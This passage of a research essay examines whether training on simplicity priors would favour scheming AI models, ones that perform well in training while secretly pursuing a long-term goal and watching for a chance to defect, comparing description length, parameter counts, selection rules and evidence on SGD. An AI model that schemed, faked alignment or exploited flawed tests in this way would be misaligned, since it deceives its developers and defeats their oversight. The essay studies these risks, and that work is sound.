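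This does not seem to be limited to maths. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 per cent of it. The pattern held across several kinds of task and several model families.

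The 13 numbers in TinyLoRA are separate from the model's own parameters, and changing one of them can change almost every weight in every matrix it controls. The change has a short description but alters billions of parameters, so the result is better evidence about description length than about parameter simplicity.

### Counting the change in bits

A parameter can hold anything from a fraction of a bit to the full 16 or 32 bits that a computer uses to store it, so it is more informative to count bits directly. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much a model learns from its training examples that also helps it with new ones. Just before the model trains on an example, they work out how many bits it would take to encode the correct answer using the model's own predictions. An answer the model expected takes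 few bits, and a surprising one takes many. They add up these costs and subtract what the finished model would need for the same number of new examples:

excess description length = (total bits for the n training answers) − n × (average bits for a new answer)

For example, if four training answers take 8, 5, 3 and 2 bits to encode, and the finished model encodes each new answer in 2 bits, the excess is 18 − (4 × 2) = 10 bits. If the answers are random, the model can't learn anything that helps with new ones, and the excess is zero on average.

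Donoway and colleagues use this measure to distinguish eliciting an ability that a model already has from teaching it a new one. When developers train only a small set of added parameters, the set may be too small to hold what the task requires, and the model then does worse than with full fine-tuning. This happened at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicitation, and at 1 bit or more for teaching. Teaching the model a relevant skill first, such as multiplication, could turn a teaching task into an elicitation task and cut the information needed by a factor of 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that a few bits from a single example often elicited much of a model's best performance, while teaching took orders of magnitude more information.

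These results fit Carlsmith's distinction between storing a concept and pointing to one, because using what a model already has takes much less than adding something new. However, they cast doubt on the rate of one parameter per bit. At 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter, a 50-bit pointer would need 500 to 5,000 parameters. Even 5,000 is only one in every 200 million parameters of a trillion-parameter model. The rate may not apply to goals at all, because excess description length depends on the training algorithm and the theory so far covers only supervised fine-tuning.

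Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, provide a count in bits for reinforcement learning. They wanted to guarantee a minimum accuracy on new problems of the same kind as those in training. The guarantee is the accuracy measured on training problems minus a penalty, whose main part is

√(C × ln 2 / 2m)

C is the number of bits needed to describe the change that training made to the model, and m is the number of training problems. A change with a short description can't contain the answers to many separate problems, so if the trained model does well on all of them, it has probably learned something general.

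To make C small, Zhu and colleagues first trained a 4-billion-parameter model in the usual way, then trained a fresh copy to imitate it. They trained the copy with TinyLoRA, using 16 numbers for each of 249 matrices, and rounded each number to one of five values. Describing the change took 3,426 bits for programming, 3,710 for general knowledge, 7,726 for maths and 7,987 for writing database queries. The copies kept 84 to 97 per cent of the first model's performance. For maths, with 456,285 problems, the penalty in the formula is about 8 percentage points. At 16 bits per parameter, the longest description is about an eight-millionth of the size of the model.

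These counts leave out the original model, the random tables and the choice of which matrices to change. Zhu and colleagues can omit these because they fixed all three before training, so they are the same for every possible result. The same method suits a comparison between two goals that training could give to one original model. But it makes the original model part of the description language, and the count depends on that language.

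All of this is indirect evidence about goals. Morris and colleagues suggest that their model already knew how to solve the problems and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers. A model can do that without changing what it is trying to achieve. The guarantee from Zhu and colleagues applies only to problems like those in training, so it doesn't help to tell a schemer from a model with the intended goal. The measurements do show that a change with a very short description can alter a model's behaviour on a wide range of inputs. Experiments that made a model misaligned with a single added vector or a rank-1 adapter (the smallest ordinary LoRA update) come closer to changing a goal.

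### What if a model has no separate goal?

Carlsmith's estimates treat the goal as a distinct part of the model with its own size. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope call the belief in such a part goal realism and reject it. They favour goal reductionism, the view that talk of goals is a way of classifying patterns of behaviour. On this view, a model learns many rules of thumb for different situations, which people may or may not find it useful to sum up as a goal. There would then be no separate set of parameters to count as the goal.

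Belrose and Pope argue that even a system with an explicit objective inside it need not pursue that objective. They imagine a hospital planning system in which a language model proposes several plans for an operation, a classifier estimates each plan's chance of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. We could count the classifier's parameters exactly, but what the system does also depends on which plans the language model tends to propose. If it proposed a vast number of plans, Belrose and Pope expect that the system would pick one that exploits the classifier's mistakes, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, rather than a cunning scheme to prevent lawsuits. So we can't use the classifier's size to judge how complex a goal the system actually pursues.

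This is a good objection to adding up the complexities of a world model, a planner and a goal, but we can still compare two whole models. Belrose and Pope accept that an agent's goal can't change unless its behaviour changes in some possible situation. A schemer and a model with the intended goal must therefore be different functions, and we can ask which has the shorter description even if neither contains a separate goal.

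The comparison can also give an upper limit. Suppose that a change with a description of e bits could turn the simplest intended-goal model into a schemer. The simplest schemer is then at most e bits more complex than that model, plus a small constant for the instruction to apply the change. If a change of the same length could turn the simplest schemer into an intended-goal model, the limit holds in both directions:

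|C(schemer) − C(intended)| ≤ e + constant

C is now the description length of a whole model, so all that matters is whether such short changes exist. They can affect one place or every layer, as the TinyLoRA parameters do.

Goal reductionism gives a reason to doubt that a goal takes up only a small part of a large model. If having a goal consists of thousands of specialised habits, a new goal might require thousands of new habits. Carlsmith makes a related point with two people who stack bricks for a million years, one because they love it and the other for money to spend on paperclips. The one who loves it may do better because so many of that person's tastes and habits concern bricks. Carlsmith finds this speculative and gives it little weight.

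A schemer that does equally well in training also needs habits that work for bricks. It could share most of them with the intended-goal model and differ in a few additions. These would include any parameters the schemer needs for its extra reasoning, which Carlsmith's 50-bit estimate leaves out. It could need few such parameters if the model already reasons well about plans and consequences, but nobody has measured how many.

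### The share under each measure

A goal can have a share of a model's complexity only if the complexities of the model's parts add up to the total, which is true on some measures but not others.

| Measure | Can a goal have a share? | Is the share small? |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | yes, counting the bits needed given the rest of the model | yes, if the model already has the concepts |
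| Parameter simplicity | yes, if one can tell which parameters it needs | yes, on Carlsmith's estimates |
| Parameter norm | yes, for a given set of weights | not necessarily |
| Flatness | no | the question doesn't apply |
| Low-frequency bias | no | the question doesn't apply |
| Computation cost | the goal itself has no clear share, but a schemer's extra reasoning does | not necessarily |

A goal's small share of a model's description length depends much less on the choice of language than the ranking of goals does. A trillion parameters at 16 bits each take up 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so a translation constant of several thousand bits makes almost no difference to the share. The shortest description of the model may be much shorter than its list of weights, but even if it were a thousand times shorter, a 50-bit pointer would be only about a three-hundred-millionth of it.

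The usual norm sums the squares of the weights, so a few large weights can account for much of the total. If a goal used a million weights, each a thousand times the typical size, they would contribute as much as a trillion typical weights. Flatness can't be divided among the weights this way, because the effect of changing one weight depends on the others.

Low-frequency measures score the whole input-output function. One can compare how much a schemer's behaviour and an intended-goal model's behaviour fluctuate, but one can't attribute any part of either score to the goal. Two models that differ in only a few parameters could also have very different scores. For example, if the last step of a network multiplies its output by some number, making that one parameter ten times larger makes the output fluctuate ten times as much everywhere.

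To estimate the share of computation, Carlsmith imagines a model with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If a schemer needs at least ten steps to conclude that it should do well in training, that reasoning takes up about 0.1 per cent of the sequence. This share is a thousand times the 0.0001 per cent of parameters in his estimate for honesty. Checking for a chance to defect would add more steps.

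The ten steps are a guess. A schemer might do this reasoning in parallel with its other work or store the conclusion, either of which would bring the share close to zero. The share could be much larger in a model that reasons in writing. If it writes 1,000 words about a problem and spends 100 of them deciding whether to play along, scheming takes up 10 per cent of its written reasoning, and making the model larger doesn't by itself reduce that share.

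## Does a small share of the model mean a small effect on which goal training selects?

A goal that takes up a small share of a model can have a huge effect on selection or almost none, depending on how training responds to complexity. Carlsmith's upper limit for the number of bits needed to point to the intended goal was 50, one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. Suppose the simplest schemer saves all 50. Predicting the effect of this saving requires a selection rule, meaning the way a difference in complexity changes the probability that training produces one model instead of another. Two people can use the same complexity measure, agree on the 50 bits, and still disagree about the odds by a factor of 10^15 because they assume different selection rules.

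### The same 50 bits under three selection rules

One possibility is that training picks at random among the models that fit the data, in proportion to their probability under the simplicity prior. Call this the sampling rule. Let B be the number of bits the two models have in common and s the rest of the schemer's description. Then

P(schemer) / P(intended) = 2^(−(B + s)) / 2^(−(B + s + 50)) = 2^50 ≈ 10^15

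B cancels, so the goal's share of the model does not affect the odds. They are the same for a model with a million parameters as for one with a trillion.

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* describes alignment researchers as "underwater" by the number of bits that favour a deceptive model over an honest one. Hubinger doesn't claim to know whether that number is nearer to 10 or to 10,000. The share of the model doesn't help to settle this, because even 10,000 bits is only one bit for every hundred million parameters in a trillion-parameter model. If the limit of 50 bits is right, and scheming adds no other complexity, the number is much nearer to 10 than to 10,000.

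Still, a 50-bit disadvantage would be hard to overcome by training models until an honest one appeared. Developers would need to train about 10^15 models to get one, compared with about a thousand at 10 bits. They would also have to recognise it by examining its internals, since Hubinger assumes that honest and deceptive models behave identically in training.

A different rule follows from the explanation that Carlsmith finds most convincing, that a simpler goal frees parameters for other work. Under this capacity rule, 50 bits are worth only the reward that the freed parameters can earn. For illustration, suppose that doubling the size of a trillion-parameter language model improves its predictions by 0.05 bits per token (a token is a word or part of a word), and that the improvement grows with the logarithm of the size. Fifty extra parameters then improve its predictions by

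0.05 × log₂(1 + 50/10^12) ≈ 3.6 × 10^(−12) bits per token

Almost any other difference between the two models would matter more than these 50 parameters. Here the gain does depend on their share of the model. In a model ten times larger, the same 50 parameters would provide roughly a tenth of the gain, and in a model with parameters to spare they would provide none.

Third, the path of training may determine which goal the model ends up with. Gradient descent improves one model step by step and doesn't compare all the finished models it might have produced. In Hubinger's account of how this could lead to scheming, a model first learns a rough proxy goal, such as getting gold coins, and then learns how training works. If an update now makes that goal long-term, the model's score jumps, because it has a reason to use everything it knows about what training rewards.

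After that, the content of the goal no longer affects the score, so training does little to change it. A model that wants gold coins would go on wanting them even if wanting stamps were 50 bits simpler. The only pressure to change would come from regularisation, which penalises things like large weights regardless of the score.

The complexity of the finished model hardly matters under this path rule, but the size of each change during training can. Hubinger thinks the path to scheming is short because it only requires extending a goal the model already has. Making the goal exactly match what the developers want could instead take many small steps, each with a smaller benefit than the last. A change with a short description could therefore be more likely because training can reach it easily, even if the resulting model isn't the simplest.

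### How much evidence would cancel 50 bits?

The odds of 10^15 to 1 assume that both models fit the training data equally well. In the two-part compression formula from Marty and colleagues, a model's total cost is L + N × D, its length in bits plus the extra bits that its errors cost over N training examples. The schemer loses its advantage when

N × (D_schemer − D_intended) = L_intended − L_schemer = 50 bits

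If N is 10^13 tokens, a plausible size for a large training set, the schemer needs to do worse by only 5 × 10^(−12) bits per token. The same calculation for Hubinger's two figures gives:

| Schemer's advantage | Odds under the sampling rule | Share of a trillion parameters, at one per bit | Extra loss per token that cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | about 1,000 to 1 | 10^(−11) | 10^(−12) bits |
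| 50 bits | about 10^15 to 1 | 5 × 10^(−11) | 5 × 10^(−12) bits |
| 10,000 bits | about 10^3,010 to 1 | 10^(−8) | 10^(−9) bits |

No experiment could detect such a small average difference in loss. But dividing by the number of tokens can mislead in the same way as dividing by the number of parameters, because only the total has to reach 50 bits. Most training text reveals nothing about a model's goal, and the two models may predict it identically. The whole difference could come from ten tokens, if the schemer's loss were 5 bits higher on each. Mistaking a trap for a real opportunity just once might add that much to a schemer's loss. The difference could also favour the schemer, for example if it exploited a flawed test that the intended-goal model did not.

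Marty and colleagues tested whether networks make this kind of trade-off. Their networks had to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. Besides the digit's shape, each image contained two clues: a colour that often indicated the right answer and a watermark from a set of patterns. They made the watermark clue more complex by adding patterns to the set.

To estimate L for each clue, they trained networks on data in which only that clue was useful and added up the extra bits the networks needed to encode new answers before learning the clue well. A clue therefore counted as simple if networks learned it from few examples. They used L and D to predict the amount of data at which networks would switch from one clue to another, then trained networks on datasets of different sizes and shuffled each clue in turn to see how much accuracy fell. The predicted and observed switching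 points had a correlation of 0.976.

The networks moved gradually from one clue to the next, while the formula predicts a sudden switch. The estimate of L also came from watching networks learn, so the experiment doesn't show that the length of a Python program would have predicted the switches equally well. The experiment does support the trade-off between a fixed penalty for complexity and a penalty for errors that grows with the amount of data. Two models that make the same predictions have no switching point, and the experiment didn't include such a pair.

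Singular learning theory, which studies Bayesian learning in models with many redundant parameters, has a similar trade-off. It compares regions of parameter space, the space of all possible settings of a model's parameters. A region's free energy is minus the logarithm of its total probability after training, so a lower free energy means a more probable region. For large n it is approximately

F = nL + λ log n

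Here n is the number of training examples, L is now the lowest average loss per example in the region, log is the natural logarithm, and λ is the learning coefficient. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) explain λ using the volume V(c) of nearby settings whose loss is within c of the minimum. As c shrinks, V(c) shrinks in proportion to c^λ. A low λ means that many settings near the best one do almost as well.

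The formula comes from estimating the region's total probability. A setting whose average loss is c above the minimum has its probability multiplied by e^(−nc), so only settings with c below about 1/n contribute much to the total. Their volume is proportional to (1/n)^λ, or n^(−λ). The total is therefore roughly e^(−nL) × n^(−λ), and taking minus the logarithm gives the formula.

Fifty bits is about 34.7 in natural-logarithm units, and the natural logarithm of 10^13 is about 29.9, so a difference of 1.16 in λ has the same effect as 50 bits. Each parameter that affects the loss independently of all the others adds one half to λ, so two or three such parameters out of a trillion produce roughly this difference.

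In two-part compression, the schemer's advantage stays at 50 bits however much data there is. In the free-energy formula, a difference in λ matters more as n grows if the losses are exactly equal. If the losses differ at all, the difference in nL eventually outweighs the difference in λ log n, because n grows faster than log n. But nobody has worked out whether schemers have a lower λ. The formula also describes ideal Bayesian learning, so it can't show that gradient descent follows the sampling rule.

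The amount of evidence needed to offset a difference in complexity also depends on how noisy training is. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) considers a process that moves the parameters toward lower loss while adding random noise. If it runs long enough, the probability of a parameter setting is proportional to e^(−C/T), where C is the total loss and T, the temperature, reflects the amount of noise. This matches Bayesian learning only when T is 1. At a temperature of 100, a difference in total loss counts for a hundredth as much, while a difference in the volume of two regions counts as much as before. Cancelling a 50-bit advantage in volume would then take 5,000 bits of evidence.

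### What the Levin bound can and can't show

One theoretical argument for the sampling rule starts from a network with random parameters. Let P(f) be the probability that it computes the function f. The Levin bound, as Carlsmith reports it, is

P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c)

K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f, and c is a constant that depends on the network and the distribution of its random parameters but not on f. Every extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have.

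Carlsmith worries that this is close to empty, because it seems to hold for any distribution over parameters. The worry comes from the way the bound is proved. Suppose a program can calculate P(f) for every function. We can then build a code that gives common functions short descriptions and rare ones long descriptions, using about −log₂ P(f) bits for f. Together, this code and the program that calculates the probabilities make up a description of f, so

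K(f) ≤ −log₂ P(f) + c

Rearranging gives the Levin bound. A function with a high probability has a short description simply because we can use its probability to describe it. This looks like the trivial simplicity that Carlsmith warns against. Carlsmith adds that Chris Mingard, who worked on the simplicity bias experiments, considers the result non-trivial.

The bound still rules out frequent selection of some functions, because K is defined on a fixed universal computer and c is roughly the length of the program that calculates the probabilities. If a short program can describe the network and its starting distribution, random parameters can only rarely produce any particular function that has no short description. A network could favour such a function only if someone built that preference into its design.

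But the bound is too weak to support odds of 10^15 to 1 for a 50-bit difference. It only sets an upper limit on probability, so a simple function could still be very rare. Also, 50 bits is only about six characters of text. A program that describes a network and calculates the probability of every function it might compute would be much longer, so c is far larger than 50 bits. The bound would still hold if the more complex of two goals were more probable.

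Measurements provide better evidence. In the experiments with seven-digit binary inputs, Mingard and colleagues found that the probability that random parameters produce a given function was at most about 2^(−aK + b), where a and b are constants and K is the function's complexity. They estimated K from how well a list of the function's outputs compressed. If a were one half, a 50-bit advantage would act like 25 bits, and the odds would fall from about 10^15 to 1 to about 30 million to 1.

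When the starting weights came from a narrow range, each extra bit of complexity roughly halved a function's probability. It also roughly doubled the number of functions, so the two effects cancelled. A random network was about as likely to compute a complex function as a simple one, although any particular complex function was very unlikely. With a wide range of weights, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times more probable than the average function, but the network still usually computed a complex one because there were so many more of them. Likewise, even if the simplest schemer were 10^15 times more probable than the simplest intended-goal model, we couldn't conclude from this which class is more probable.

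A complete list of outputs for one of these functions is only 128 bits long, so a 50-bit difference is a large part of the range. Nobody has checked whether the same exponential rule holds for a 50-bit difference between two models that each take billions of bits to describe.

### Does gradient descent behave like random sampling?

Random parameters may favour simple functions, but developers train models by gradient descent, not by drawing parameters at random. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) provided early evidence that the results are similar. It found that variants of gradient descent produced particular functions about as often as roughly uniform sampling among the parameters that fit the data did.

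Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues made a much larger comparison in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method. In one experiment they trained a network a million times on 10,000 images to tell odd digits from even ones, and recorded its answers on 100 new images. There are 2^100 possible sets of answers, or about 10^30. The researchers estimated how often random sampling would produce each set, using an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

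A few dozen sets of answers accounted for 90 per cent of the probability under both gradient descent and random sampling. For these common sets, the two methods' probabilities usually agreed within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88 per cent for gradient descent and 1.61 per cent for random sampling. Hubinger cites this line of work as evidence that the path of training doesn't matter much.

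A factor of ten is only about 3.3 bits, so the agreement was close. But it covered only functions common enough to appear in a million training runs. If one function is 2^50 times less probable than another, a million runs will almost certainly not produce it, so nobody can check whether gradient descent makes it equally rare. Mingard and colleagues could only conjecture that the pattern continued for improbable functions.

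Later tests had more mixed results. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, used guess and check, which draws random weights repeatedly and keeps a network only if it gets every training example right. The networks found this way did worse on new examples than those trained by gradient descent. The experiments stopped at 32 training examples because a random function has a 1 in 2^n chance of matching n yes-or-no answers, which is about 1 in 4 billion for 32.

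*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) compares this result with a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, which used larger datasets and found that typical parameter settings with a low training loss often did at least as well on new data as settings found by gradient descent. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They studied small networks in which every weight was either +1 or −1, and used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many of the settings that fit all the training images reached each level of accuracy on new ones.

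For the basic network on handwritten digits, the results were:

| Training images | Typical accuracy of random settings that fit | Average accuracy after SGD | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 27.4 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 11.7 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 6.7 |

Across three networks and two sets of images, the difference generally shrank with more data, though not at every step. At 600 images, SGD was still ahead by 6.7 to 11.7 points.

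This remaining lead is a problem for calculating exact odds with the sampling rule. The number of settings fell off very steeply on either side of the typical accuracy, so gradient descent regularly reached settings that random sampling would almost never reach. Two methods can also be equally accurate but make different mistakes, so even if the gap disappeared completely, that wouldn't show that they choose the same functions.

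The similarity may also depend on the shape of the network. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorisation, a simple mathematical stand-in for a neural network. They proved that guess and check generalises better as depth increases but worse as width increases.

Scherlis and Belrose think that training real networks probably does not amount to sampling from the simplicity bias built into their parameters. (Belrose also co-wrote the essay against counting arguments for scheming.) They find a weaker claim more plausible, that the probability of ending up in a basin (a region that leads down to a low loss) is proportional to its volume under the starting distribution. This proportionality fails within a basin because gradient descent moves faster in steep directions than in shallow ones.

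It isn't clear that the weaker version applies to goals. If a very short change can turn an intended-goal model into a schemer without raising the training loss, the two models may lie in the same basin. We then couldn't use the relative volumes of different basins to predict whether training selects the schemer or the intended-goal model.

Current methods can't measure a 50-bit difference in volume directly either. Scherlis and Belrose estimated the chance of drawing random parameters that behave almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters. Their estimate was 1 in 10^360,000,000, or about 1.2 billion bits. A 50-bit difference would change that exponent by only 15. The simplest version of their method is usually wrong by millions of orders of magnitude, and they don't know how close their improved version comes to the true volume.

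### Evidence about the path of training

Hubinger gives several examples of training runs that began similarly but ended differently. Researchers trained copies of BERT, an early language model, on the same data, and some copies handled new tasks very differently from others. In reinforcement learning, one run can succeed while another with an identical set-up learns almost nothing. Such results show that chance events during training can affect behaviour on new inputs, which is where a schemer and an intended-goal model would differ.

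Other results suggest that different training paths lead to the same outcome. In grokking, a network trained on arithmetic gets new problems wrong for a long time and then settles on an exact method. Hubinger takes this as evidence that the final method didn't depend on what happened earlier. However, the exact method solves problems that the earlier network got wrong. The choice between two goals that earn the same reward may depend more on the path, because the reward doesn't push training from one to the other.

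The selection rules also imply different goals for a schemer. Carlsmith notes that if training selects strongly for simple goals and the path doesn't matter, a schemer should have one of the simplest long-term goals its world model allows. If "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest, training on gold coins would produce a model with that goal. Carlsmith doubts this, and in most stories about schemers the goal is instead related to the training task, such as getting gold things forever. The path rule easily explains that connection. The sampling rule could explain it if concepts that matter in training have shorter pointers, but shorter pointers would also favour the intended goal and reduce the schemer's 50-bit advantage.

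Strong selection for simplicity could even remove a model's reason to scheme. Suppose a model has a long-term goal that isn't the simplest available. If it knows that training will keep replacing its goal with simpler ones, it has less to gain from performing well, because that won't protect the goal. Hubinger replied that the model should still perform well, since training might favour its goal. Carlsmith answered that a model that can tell its goal isn't the simplest would have no reason to expect this.

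## Which other rankings of goals reverse when the measure changes?

Whether a schemer is simpler than a model with the intended goal depends on whether we measure simplicity by description length or by amount of computation. Several other comparisons in the debate also reverse when the measure changes. Some reverse even when we use only description length, because the length of a description depends on the language it is written in.

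### The invariance theorem and a gap of 50 bits

Let K_U(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces x on a universal computer U, and K_V(x) the same for another universal computer V. The invariance theorem states that for every x

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The translation constant c depends on U and V but not on x. The theorem holds because a universal computer can imitate any other. A program for V will run on U with an interpreter in front of it, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the length of that interpreter. The same argument bounds K_V(x) in terms of K_U(x), and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

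A change of language can lengthen the description of one goal and shorten that of another, so the gap between them can change by as much as the combined length of the two interpreters. Carlsmith estimates that the schemer saves at most 50 bits. A 50-bit lead is certain to survive a change of language only if the two interpreters together take fewer than 50 bits. An interpreter that filled one page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 bits, and interpreters for everyday programming languages are much longer.

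So the theorem doesn't determine the ranking. It doesn't show that the ranking reverses either, because c is only an upper limit. If one language needs 300 more bits than another for every goal, perhaps because each program has to begin with the same few lines, the gaps between goals stay the same.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that the theorem's value depends on whether we choose the computers or the string first. For two fixed computers, the difference in complexity per symbol shrinks towards zero as strings get longer, but if we choose the computers after fixing the string, the difference can be any size. In the debate over learned goals, the goals are fixed and may be short, and people choose the language afterwards.

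Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, shows how much a string's complexity can depend on the choice of universal computer. A string of a million random bits almost certainly has no short program on an ordinary universal computer. But a second computer can be rigged to print that string whenever its input is 0. If the input begins with 1, the rigged computer drops the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary computer would. The rigged computer is therefore universal, and programs for the ordinary one need only one extra bit to run on it, but the random string now takes one bit instead of about a million. The same construction can make any chosen goal the simplest.

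Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, call such cases a philosophical nuisance and suggest a way to exclude them. They would count a computer as natural if its interpreter on an agreed reference computer is short. The rigged computer fails this test because its interpreter must contain the million random bits. They admit there is no agreed reference computer, and that picking the most natural one would be circular.

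Even with a reference computer, this test is too coarse to rank goals. Suppose one goal takes 100 bits and another takes 50. A computer with the longer goal built in as a one-bit program reverses the ranking, and its interpreter needs only those 100 bits and a few instructions. Any limit on interpreter length that is high enough to allow ordinary programming languages would also allow this computer.

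Müller tried to define complexity without choosing a reference computer. Unnatural computers should be hard to imitate, so if universal computers imitated one another at random, the process might spend most of its time at natural ones. But Müller proved that the process has no stable long-run distribution, because it can forever follow a series of computers that are each very likely to imitate the next. Restricting the process to a smaller set of computers can give it a stable distribution, but then we have to choose the set.

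According to *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), different choices of computer lead to different priors and predictions, but the predictions converge with more data. This helps a learner that sees each symbol after predicting it, but it doesn't help us choose between two goals that produce the same behaviour throughout training. Convergence is similarly limited for AIXI, an idealised agent that uses the simplicity prior to decide how to act. Changing the computer alters a predictor's number of errors only by a constant, but AIXI has no such guarantee, and a bad choice of computer can have drastic consequences (Leike, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, 2016).

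### Does a world model already contain the interpreters?

A capable model may already contain interpreters for many programming languages, in which case their length need not count toward a goal's complexity. We can express this with what Rathmanner and Hutter call conditional complexity. K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when the computer also receives y as input. Let y be a world model that contains working interpreters for 1,000 languages. Picking out one of them takes about 10 bits. Translating in both directions then takes about 20 bits, so switching between two of these languages would not reverse a ranking with a 50-bit gap.

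The program still has to find the interpreter inside y. The world model of a large network is spread over perhaps a trillion numbers. Ten bits are enough to pick out an interpreter only if the computer already has a routine for locating interpreters among those numbers. Such a routine could be long, and different computers would need different ones. We could supply every computer with the same routine, but then its design would affect which goals have short descriptions. Leike makes the same criticism of requiring a short interpreter on a reference machine, since we would still have to choose that machine.

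A language model can know how a language works without having an interpreter for it. It can often work out what a short program does, but it may not be able to use this ability to decode its own goal.

The complexity of a goal depends on what the model already contains. This suggests measuring complexity in the encoding that the network itself uses for its goals, since training adjusts that particular network. A ranking in Python matters only if it agrees with the ranking in the network's encoding, and researchers don't know what that encoding is.

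### Reordering the concept database

Carlsmith's database of numbered concepts is a guess at such a code. In one version of the example, pleasure takes 23 parameters to store and is concept number 15, while wabi-sabi takes 10,000 parameters and is number 125,355. In binary, 15 has four digits and 125,355 has 17, so pleasure is simpler by 13 bits and has odds of about 8,000 to 1 under the simplicity prior.

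This result depends on the order of the entries and on how the model encodes addresses. If addresses vary in length, the encoding must also mark where each one ends. A standard method writes the address in binary and puts one zero in front for every digit after the first, so 15, which is 1111 in binary, becomes 0001111.

| Database | Bits for pleasure | Bits for wabi-sabi | Simpler goal |
|---|---|---|---|
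| Cheapest concepts first, plain binary addresses | 4 | 17 | pleasure |
| Same order, with zeros to mark the length | 7 | 33 | pleasure |
| The two entries swapped, plain binary addresses | 17 | 4 | wabi-sabi |
| Every address padded to 17 digits | 17 | 17 | neither |

Marking the lengths doubles the gap from 13 to 26 bits and raises the odds to about 67 million to 1. Swapping the two entries reverses the ranking without changing either concept.

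Müller argues that every attempt to remove the arbitrary constant from description length will run into this problem. For example, to measure the complexity of the state of a box of gas, we first have to write the state as a string. We could list the particles' positions before or after their velocities. Switching between these formats amounts to renaming the states, which can change their complexities. Renumbering a database likewise renames concepts and can change their complexities.

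In a trained network, we wouldn't choose the order, but we would need to know what determines it. Carlsmith observes that the example works only if concepts that are easy to store are also easy to look up, which needs an explanation. Some concepts may be easy to store but hard to look up, or the reverse. Although physics can describe hydrogen briefly and a threat is hard to define, Carlsmith suggests that humans find the concept of a threat simpler, because threats mattered much more in the environment where humans evolved.

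Even in a single language, goals can therefore rank differently depending on whether we measure the full description of a goal or only the instruction that points to an existing copy. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a long, complex string repeated many times. Its description is long, but a computer that already has one copy needs only an instruction to repeat it. The copy doesn't shorten the description of an unrelated string of moderate length, so the repeated string goes from being the more complex of the two to being the simpler once the copy is available. The intended goal may likewise be hard to learn but easy to adopt afterwards, which fits what Donoway and colleagues found when they compared teaching an ability with eliciting it.

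### The goal alone or the whole program

Mallen and Shlegeris note in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that talk of a simplicity prior usually refers to the goal alone and leaves out the other weights involved in pursuing it. This matters most for schemers. Redwood Research points out that a schemer also needs something like a rule to seek success in training only while that is the best way to serve its long-term goal.

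Suppose this rule combines 12 of the model's concepts, each with a 17-bit address, so that it takes 12 × 17 = 204 bits. A schemer whose goal is 50 bits shorter would still be 154 bits longer overall than a model that doesn't need the rule. Measuring the whole program instead of the goal alone would therefore reverse the ranking and make the schemer the more complex of the two.

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* Hubinger says that the schemer works out this rule when it runs, which would reduce the 204 bits to zero. This is plausible if ordinary tasks have already taught the model to give up something now for a larger gain later. But the general planner would have to reach the right conclusion without help. If training had to add even 50 bits of program to make the model check whether it is still in training, for example, that would cancel the schemer's whole saving.

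### Simple and complicated training objectives

Hubinger's case for schemers gets stronger as the training objective gets more complex, but how much stronger depends on the measure of complexity. If a model has to encode the objective in full, every detail adds bits. If it can use the addresses of concepts it already has, the number of bits depends mainly on how many concepts the objective needs. Being helpful, harmless and honest would take three addresses, or 51 bits at 17 bits each. A single-concept objective would take one address, however many parameters went into learning the concept.

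When the measure is the amount of computation, a more complicated objective puts the schemer at a disadvantage, because the schemer takes longer to work out what the developers want. This doesn't apply if the tasks force every model to work that out anyway.

People also disagree about which objectives are simple. Hubinger counts accurate text prediction as a very simple goal, but Carlsmith doesn't see why it should be much simpler than getting reward in the current round of training. The training program computes both the prediction error and the reward, so it is hard to say how the two goals differ in simplicity without specifying the language used to describe them.

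### Schemer or reward-seeker

In Carlsmith's database, the address of reward has 16 binary digits and the address of the simplest scheming goal has at most seven, so the scheming goal is simpler by at least 9 bits.

Renumbering the database is less likely to reverse this ranking than the one between pleasure and wabi-sabi, because many concepts could serve as a schemer's goal. If 1,000 concepts could serve and the order were random, reward would come before all of them in only 1 of 1,001 cases. But the order is probably not random. Reward matters a great deal in training, and if that gives it a very short address, the schemer's advantage could disappear.

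It isn't clear that reward is a simple concept. "Reward" is one word in English, but that is weak evidence that a network can encode it in a short piece of code. Redwood Research treats reward as simple, while Hubinger thinks a model is unlikely to care about reward literally, because reward is usually complex to specify in terms of the model's environment. It might mean the result of a formula or the values held in certain transistors. Hubinger expects the simplest targets to be things the model already represents directly, such as people.

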